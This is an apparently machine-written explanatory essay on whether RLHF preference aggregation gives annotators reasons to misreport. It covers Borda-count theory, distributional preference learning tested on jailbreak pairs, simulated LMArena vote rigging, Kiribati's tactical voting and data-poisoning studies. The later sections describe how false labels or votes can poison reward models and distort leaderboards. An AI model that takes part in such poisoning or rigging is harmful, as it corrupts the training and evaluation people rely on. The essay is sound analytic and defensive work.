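| Faces the same pairs but always chooses the higher score | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Uses Bradley-Terry probabilities but only ever chooses between a and b | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Writes one of the four responses, with probability proportional to e^score | 4.7 | 5.8 |
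| Always writes the top-scoring response | 2 | 10 |

The first row is the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the only one in which the lie backfires. The lie raises b's chance of beating a from 33% to 61%, but it also lets c beat b 22% of the time and a 30% of the time. With honest labels, c would never beat either. These losses slightly outweigh the gain.

In the second row, the lie puts b above a but leaves c and d below both, so the model still rejects c and d every time and the false labels do the annotator no harm. In the third row, the questions on which lying would have hurt the annotator are never asked.

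So the Borda count alone does not create the incentive to misreport. In the first row, the third annotator's utility depends on all four Borda counts, each weighted by how much the annotator likes that response. A false label moves some of the count from a response the annotator likes more to one they like less, which can only lower their utility. Lying becomes worthwhile when the model acts on the order of the scores, or when it rarely has to choose among the responses the lie promoted.

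Real chatbots seem closer to the lower rows of the table. They choose from a vast number of possible responses instead of two, and a weak drift penalty lets training push them towards the highest-scoring ones. A trained chatbot also rarely produces the poor responses that annotators compared early on, so the choices it faces no longer match the ones they judged. Even then, a lie can backfire on an annotator who only mildly prefers one leading response to another, as the earlier calculation showed.

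### What random dictatorship costs

Even where pooled RLHF rewards honesty, the result may be poor. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the improvement over answering every question with a coin toss. They prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare when a few people feel strongly about something and most people lean slightly the other way.

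Suppose 10% of annotators would gain 10 units from a response that mentions the Pell Grant, and the other 90% would lose 1 unit. Mentioning it would produce an average gain of 0.1 units per person. A random dictatorship would still leave it out 90% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, which would leave it out half the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the loss on four sets of real choices. They fitted weights to each participant's choices and calculated the welfare a random dictatorship would achieve if every participant were equally likely to be drawn. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

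| Dataset | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment (chatbot responses) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is smaller where people agree more, and it is far below the worst case. The Community Alignment figure, which comes from 2,387 annotators, is the most relevant to RLHF. Under the theorem's conditions, pooled RLHF would lose the same 26%. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced each chatbot response to 15 features, and the fitted weights correctly predicted only 74.5% of the choices held back for testing. The calculation misses any disagreement those features don't capture, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

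## What experiments and real votes show

Neither the theorems on truthful reporting nor the experiments in the original paper measure how much false answers would change a ranking built from real people's comparisons.

### The original experiments

To check the Borda result, Siththaranjan and colleagues used the numbers from 0 to 1 as options. An option below 0.8 has a utility equal to its number. An option at 0.8 or above has a utility of either twice its number or zero, depending on a coin toss hidden from the reward model. These top options have the highest average utility but only middling Borda counts. For example, an option at 0.9 ties with one at 0.4. The scores from standard preference learning closely followed the Borda counts, as the theorem predicts.

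The paper's remedy for hidden context, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. The mean-and-variance version uses a normal distribution, and the categorical version divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores. DPL predicts a comparison by calculating the probability that a score drawn at random from one response's distribution exceeds one drawn from the other's. Training adjusts the distributions until these predictions fit the recorded choices. A response that annotators disagree about gets a wide distribution, however much data the developer collects.

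A risk-averse developer can then judge each response by the low end of its score distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01 quantile, the score that only 1% of random draws fall below.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The prompts in the two halves were so different that a model could guess the standard from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They trained reward models on the result and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

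| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

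With both kinds of label, risk-averse categorical DPL cut the failures from 25.1% to 13.4% (47 pairs to 25) and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The improvement came from the risk aversion, since DPL without it did worse than standard learning. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing responses and did not train a chatbot with these rewards.

Nobody in these tests misreported their preferences to gain an advantage. The disagreement in the data came from two sets of instructions, so the results don't show whether DPL would protect a reward model from misreporting.

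Risk aversion might make misreporting more rewarding. Suppose everyone rates response *a* highly and response *b* in the middle. If 2% of annotators start ranking *a* last, *a*'s Borda count falls by at most 0.02. But under categorical DPL, those annotators could shift 2% of *a*'s probability to the bottom score. *a*'s 0.01 quantile would drop to that score, and *b* would overtake *a*. A little over 1% of annotators would have something close to a veto, and anyone with a mild objection to a response would gain by exaggerating it.

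Real reward models would probably be less sensitive than this, because a neural network smooths its scores across similar responses and ordinary labelling errors give every response a tail of low scores. The group could also only lower a response's standing, not raise it, although lowering all of a response's rivals would have much the same effect as raising it. This weakness would be hard to remove without losing the benefit, since risk aversion works by giving a few strong objections a lot of weight.

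### Simulated manipulation of a leaderboard

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report the closest direct test in *Leaderboard Hacking*. They start from the Borda result and ask whether the known weaknesses of the Borda count carry over to rankings of AI models. Hadfield-Menell is a co-author, and Fleisig co-wrote the 2024 paper that called strategyproofness a less pressing concern for RLHF.

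Their data come from LMArena, a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model and ranks the models by score. This ranking matches the theorem better than a neural reward model does because each ranked model has its own score, but the match is imperfect because some models appear in far more votes than others.

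Fleisig and colleagues took more than 100,000 public votes on 55 models and simulated adding up to 10,000 strategic votes. For each new vote, they drew a random pair of models and chose whichever answer most improved the rank of a target model. With 55 models, the target appears in about one random pair in 28, so nearly all of these votes were between two other models.

Such votes matter because the ranking depends on each model's record against all the others, so voters can bury a model in the same way that annotators can bury a response. Suppose each pair of models A, B and C has been compared 100 times. B beat A 55 times, and both beat C 70 times, so B has 125 wins and A has 115. If 11 of the people who preferred B to C had voted for C instead, B would have 114 wins and A would lead, even though no vote involving A had changed.

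The false votes raised targets by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models could rise by more than ten. Many could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the total. Fleisig and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, voting for the target whenever it appeared and otherwise for the worse of the two models. This rule moved models by up to 15 places and got 15 of them into the top five, compared with eight for the more careful method.

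In simulations for *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) had already found that rigging votes on all pairs of models works better for raising one model's ranking than rigging only the votes that involve that model.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested two methods in which every vote is honest. Nomination, their version of agenda manipulation, adds as many as ten copies of a model that the target beats more reliably than its rivals do. Prompting adds questions on which the target does unusually well. For example, extra prompts in Hungarian raised the model Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place.

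| Method | False votes? | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, best answer calculated each time | Yes | 20 places |
| Voting, crude rule | Yes | 15 places |
| Nomination | No | 15 places |
| Prompting | No | 15 places |
| Nomination with prompting | No | 45 places |

The rise of 45 places is an outlier, since only nine models moved more than ten places under the combined method. Even so, honest votes on a carefully chosen set of models and questions did about as much damage as dishonest ones. For RLHF, this suggests that who controls the prompts and responses deserves as much attention as whether annotators are honest.

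Changes in rank can also exaggerate the effect of false votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the models easiest to move with false votes sat just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, so a small rise in score could move them up many places. Training a chatbot depends on the size of the reward model's scores as well as their order, so a jump of 20 places doesn't translate into an equally large change in the chatbot.

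The study was a simulation, and for ethical reasons Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move the live rankings. Their main results assume that voters can tell which models they are judging, which LMArena tries to prevent. The number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so 2% would be over 100,000, but its code and search leaderboards are about as small as the dataset in the study.

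### A defence that gives less weight to low rankings

Fleisig and colleagues propose a defence based on the Dowdall rule, a variant of the Borda count that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, so rearranging the bottom of a ballot changes very little. A true Dowdall count needs each voter's full ranking, which pairwise votes don't supply, so they instead rank the models once by their head-to-head wins and give more weight to wins by highly ranked models.

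With the setting they preferred, a win by the model ranked r has weight 0.25 + 0.75/r. This cut the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average of each model's best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. A milder weight of 0.5 + 0.5/r cut the largest gain to 10 places and the average to 2.63. The full Dowdall weight of 1/r did worse than both, with a largest gain of 12 places and an average of 4.39.

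They tested the defence only against nomination. It should also weaken burying, since at the preferred setting a false win for the model ranked 50th would count for about a quarter as much as a win for the top model. But nobody has measured this, and false votes can distort the ranking that the weights depend on.

### Kiribati and Nauru

Political elections provide evidence about voters who had something to gain. The parliament of Kiribati, a Pacific island republic, used a form of the Borda count to choose up to four candidates for president, who then faced a public vote. Each member gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four candidates. Reilly (2002) reports the 1991 result in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, drawing on a study by Howard Van Trease.

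| Candidate | Group | First choices | Points | Nominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teatao Teannaki | Government | 16 | 78 | Yes |
| Roniti Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 69 | Yes |
| Boanareke Boanareke | Government | 0 | 68 | Yes |
| Beniamina Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 63 | Yes |
| Teburoro Tito | Opposition | 10 | 53 | No |
| Matakite Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 32 | No |
| Tabwea Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 25 | No |
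| Tewareka Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 22 | No |

The government and the Waaki ae Boou group had agreed to trade votes. The totals are consistent with most of their members ranking their own leader first, two minor allies second and third, and the other group's leader fourth. This shut out Tito and Tentoa, two of the country's more popular politicians. The two minor allies did not campaign and together won less than 10% of the public vote. If only first choices had counted, Tito and Tentoa would have taken the allies' places.

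The agreement to trade votes makes tactical ranking a much more likely explanation than sincere preference. The totals alone do not prove that members lied, since some may sincerely have preferred any ally to any opponent. The coalition was large, with 28 of the 41 first choices, and its members knew one another and could coordinate.

The *Election of the Beretitenti (Amendment) Act 2002*, which Tito signed as president, replaced Kiribati's procedure. Members now cast one vote in each of two rounds, and the top two candidates in each round win nomination. The official aim was to simplify the process. The new rule wouldn't have stopped the 1991 coalition, because 28 members could have split 14–14 between two candidates in each round and beaten anyone the other 13 supported.

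Nauru, another Pacific republic, has elected its parliament by the Dowdall rule since 1971. Reilly found no evidence of seriously harmful tactical voting there, but also "precious little evidence for its absence". He thought such voting unlikely in mass elections because voters would need a lot of information and coordination. Ordinary annotators are much like those voters, since they rarely know how others have answered. An organised group of annotators would be more like the members of Kiribati's parliament.

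### False feedback in model training

Experiments on data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, show that false preference labels can change a trained model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews several of these experiments, and *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites studies in which corrupting less than 1% of the preference data was enough to change the model. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the most realistic attacker is arguably an annotator who can change the labels but not the responses. Annotators in the Borda argument also control only the labels.

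Theoretical work is less alarming, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis by Nika and colleagues, who found that misleading RLHF may require adding many false comparisons. The two sets of findings may be compatible, since changing a model's behaviour on a few prompts probably takes less false data than changing it everywhere.

These experiments are evidence of what false labels can do, but not much evidence of whether anyone has a reason to supply them. The researchers picked labels to cause a particular failure, whereas the Borda argument is about people who want a chatbot to suit them better. They also often assume that an attacker has access to the labeling process. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which covers image generators, calls an attacker's access to crowdworkers "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact". *LLM Hypnosis*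 (2025) considers a more open route, the feedback that ordinary users give.

No research appears to document a case of annotators or users misreporting their preferences to steer a working chatbot. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a developer can't easily tell a tactical answer from a sincere but unusual one using the labels alone.

### Unstable answers

Annotators who aren't trying to influence anything can still give answers that reflect no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such answers in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, one annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of paired ratings for prompts with the same meaning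 differed by more than 30 points. That figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, each rated by many people.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority judgement on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half.

A simpler explanation is that some people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and that it varied with the wording and type of content. They also argue that random error would not push ratings in one direction. But if most of the prompts are harmful, careless answers alone would lower the average, so the direction of the gap does not rule out inattention.

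Both datasets use numerical ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier. Their results therefore don't show how unstable ordinary RLHF comparisons are, but they do make it risky to assume that every odd label is tactical.

Unstable answers and strategic lies need different remedies. A developer can find unstable answers by asking the same question twice, but a person who always marks down the same rival will pass that test. Removing inconsistent annotators can help the liars. If 5% of annotators are lying and the developer drops the 20% who are honest but erratic, the liars' share rises to 6.25%. Keeping the erratic annotators can also help the liars. If a fifth of all honest answers are coin tosses, a majority of 55% to 45% shrinks to 54% to 46%, so fewer lies can overturn it.

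*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with human participants in which people's beliefs about a system's abilities significantly affected the preferences they gave. Simple interventions could change those beliefs. Someone who doubts that a system can carry out an ambitious plan might honestly choose a more modest one. A developer who assumed that people judge only the plan itself could mistake this for misreporting.

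### Who would gain from lying

Annotators who are paid by the task probably gain most by working quickly and passing their employer's checks. They may not be asked about their own tastes. Anthropic asked its HH-RLHF raters to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, not their personal preference. A rater who lied to steer the model would also risk losing the work.

Users have more of a stake in the chatbot's answers, and they face no penalty for a false rating. But one user among a million has very little effect, so few would bother to work out a tactic. Exaggerating is easier, because a user only has to give a mediocre response a bad rating.

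Activists could have both a motive to misreport and enough people to influence the data. Even with a small share of the whole dataset, they could supply much of the data on a subject that few other people rate, such as a local political dispute. They would still need access, which is easier to get through a public feedback button than through a company's hired workforce.

Companies have the clearest financial motive, at least on leaderboards. Fleisig and colleagues point out that rankings affect publicity, funding and revenue. The LMArena votes they studied are openly licensed, so other developers can use them to train reward models. A company that rigged votes only to improve its rank could also distort the training of other companies' chatbots.
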